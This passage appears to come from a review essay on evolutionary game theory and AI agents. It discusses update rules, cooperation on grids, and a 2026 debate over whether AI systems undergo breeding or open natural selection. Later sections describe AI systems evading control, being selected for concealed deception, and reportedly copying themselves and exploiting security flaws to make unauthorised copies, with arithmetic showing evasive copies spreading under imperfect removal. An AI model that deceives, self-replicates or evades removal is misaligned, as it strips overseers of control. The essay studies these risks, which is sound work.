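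Roca and colleagues attribute the contrast between the games to clustering. Suppose cooperators in a stag hunt earn more than defectors once 60% of their partners cooperate. If half the population cooperates but some cooperators have 70% cooperating neighbours, cooperation can spread from those clusters. In a snowdrift game, cooperators earn more than defectors when fewer than 60% of their partners cooperate. Clustered cooperators reach that limit sooner, so cooperation stops growing before 60% of the population cooperates.

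An earlier study by Hauert had concluded that the effects of space hardly depended on the update rule. Roca and colleagues found that its simulations had stopped after 48 time steps, when populations of that size needed well over 1,000 to settle. Some rules change a population much faster than others, so a comparison can mislead if every rule gets the same short run.

These results are for players that don't respond to others' earlier moves, but they may still be useful for language-model agents. Conditional strategies often turn a repeated prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each type does best among its own kind. The ChatGPT-4o Default payoffs have this form, so placing these agents on a grid should help cooperation under most rules. Running that experiment would be a good test of how far the older theory applies to them.

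Roca and colleagues doubted that any general law would apply across a wide range of practical settings. They recommended closely modelling the game, update rule and population structure of each specific case. For AI agents, this means deciding what real process the update rule represents.

### Users, developers and failing firms

The main candidates differ in who makes the decision and what that person or organisation can see:

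| Real process | Closest rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Users switch to an assistant that works better for someone they know | Fermi rule | Habit, switching costs, advertising |
| A developer tests several models or prompts and keeps the best | Truncation selection | Goals other than the score, such as safety |
| Firms close when they run out of money | Survival threshold | Investors who cover losses |
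| New firms imitate successful ones while others leave for unrelated reasons | Moran process | Exits caused by poor performance |

Willis and colleagues (2026) chose the Fermi rule for the first of these processes and list brand loyalty and switching costs among their omissions. A switching cost that is the same for everyone slows change without altering which assistant has the advantage. At β = 1, even a cost as large as the whole payoff range lowers the net pull of a 0.1 advantage only from 0.050 to 0.039. Loyalty to one brand, however, could change the winner because it acts like a bonus for only one type.

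When a developer makes the decision, the relevant score is probably an average over many users, and this can change the incentive to cooperate. Suppose one developer's model plays the public goods game for a share *s* of the group. Contributions double, so each unit that one of its users contributes returns 2*s* units to its users combined. They gain as a whole if the model serves more than half the group, although in a group of 64 the user who contributed the unit gets back only 1/32 of it. But if the developer judges its model by whether its users do better than a rival's, free riding is again the better strategy, because the rival's users benefit equally from a contribution they didn't make.

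The rule in the arithmetic markets can represent more than one process. Pilgrim and colleagues use bankruptcy and replacement to represent people trying out different prompts or supporting software, dropping those that perform badly and copying those that do well. On that interpretation, an agent is removed because its owner gives up on it, and the threshold represents how much poor performance the owner will tolerate. If the rule instead represents a firm running out of money, the starting balance and the size of possible losses need to match those of real firms, because they determine how often bad luck alone causes a failure.

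A simulation can still be sound if its selection rule differs from the process it is meant to represent, but the mismatch limits what the result can support. If cooperation survives under the Fermi rule and collapses under truncation, it may last among users who imitate one another but fail when developers keep only the top performers.

### Do AI systems undergo natural selection?

In 2026, PNAS published an exchange about how far real AI systems are subject to selection of this kind. Müller and colleagues began it in April with a paper on evolvable AI that distinguishes breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. The philosopher Maarten Boudry responded that AI systems are domesticated and that a dangerous form of evolution is further off than they suggest. Both sides agree that human breeding can meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, and that uncontrolled evolution of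 self-copying AI would be dangerous.

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people decide which systems to keep and copy, and that they mostly want obedient and helpful ones. Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody controls the process centrally, because users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify openly available models. Boudry replies that many farmers and dog owners also bred crops and dogs without central control, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

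Boudry applies the same reasoning to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The system fits the breeder scenario because an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on its results in coding tests that people chose. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, see it as a step towards an ecosystem.

The best counterargument is that breeding itself can go wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

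They also argue that AI differs from livestock in what people select for. Breeders selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which did not help the animals escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selecting AI systems for greater cognitive ability will make them better at deceiving people and evading control. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control. This is a good objection to the idea that ability automatically brings a wish to escape, but it is less relevant to agents that can write and run software, because a chess program can only choose chess moves.

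Boudry adds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by visible traits, and that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. The second point is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier argument that laboratories retrain models when they notice deception. Such retraining leaves the deception that laboratories miss, so success at deceiving affects what remains. The process can still be domestication, but it may accidentally select for concealment.

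Boudry seems right that most current selection is breeding, since people or companies still decide which models to train, sell and use. But breeding does not necessarily produce cooperation, because docility towards an owner is a different trait from cooperation with strangers. In the 512-user simulation, human users make every choice, and cooperation still collapses in large groups because users select assistants that serve them, not ones that treat other people's assistants well.

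### The rules that fit each view

If Boudry is right, the realistic rules are those in which people set the score, such as truncation selection on a developer's tests or Fermi copying between users. Different groups of users should select for different traits. A designer could also include obedience or safety in the score instead of using game payoff alone.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes an intermediate case in which people control fitness by deciding which systems receive computing resources, while the AI programs determine what their successors are like. Simulations in which a program selects the parents and a language model writes the new strategies already have this structure, so the bias in the model's rewriting matters as much as the selection rule.

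A survival threshold would fit an ecosystem scenario better than truncation, because agents would copy themselves when they had enough money or computing power and disappear when they ran out. The population size would vary, and an agent's fitness would be its number of surviving copies, with no separate score for the program to rank. Of the experiments with language-model agents above, the hunter-gatherer simulation comes closest to this design, although its researchers still set the conditions for birth and the resources it uses up.

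Such a simulation should also include attempts to remove copies, because Müller and colleagues expect imperfect control to select for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each attempt removes 90% of ordinary copies but only 50% of evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate. Evasive copies that start at 1% of the population make up 5% after one attempt, 20% after two and 56% after three. Boudry accepts that this could happen, but expects a continuing arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security software, rather than a permanent victory for either side. The simulation could represent this by letting the removal method evolve too.

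Müller and colleagues say the transition to an ecosystem may be near, because AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. These results show that AI systems can reproduce, but not that the copies persist outside a test, vary and compete over many generations, as an ecosystem rule assumes.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell the two scenarios apart, and propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole agent system as well as the model. Simulation designers have to set some of the relevant quantities themselves: how many copies appear without a person's decision, how closely they resemble their parents, and how much their behaviour affects whether they are copied again. Measuring these in real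 deployments would give designers a better reason than convention for choosing an update rule.
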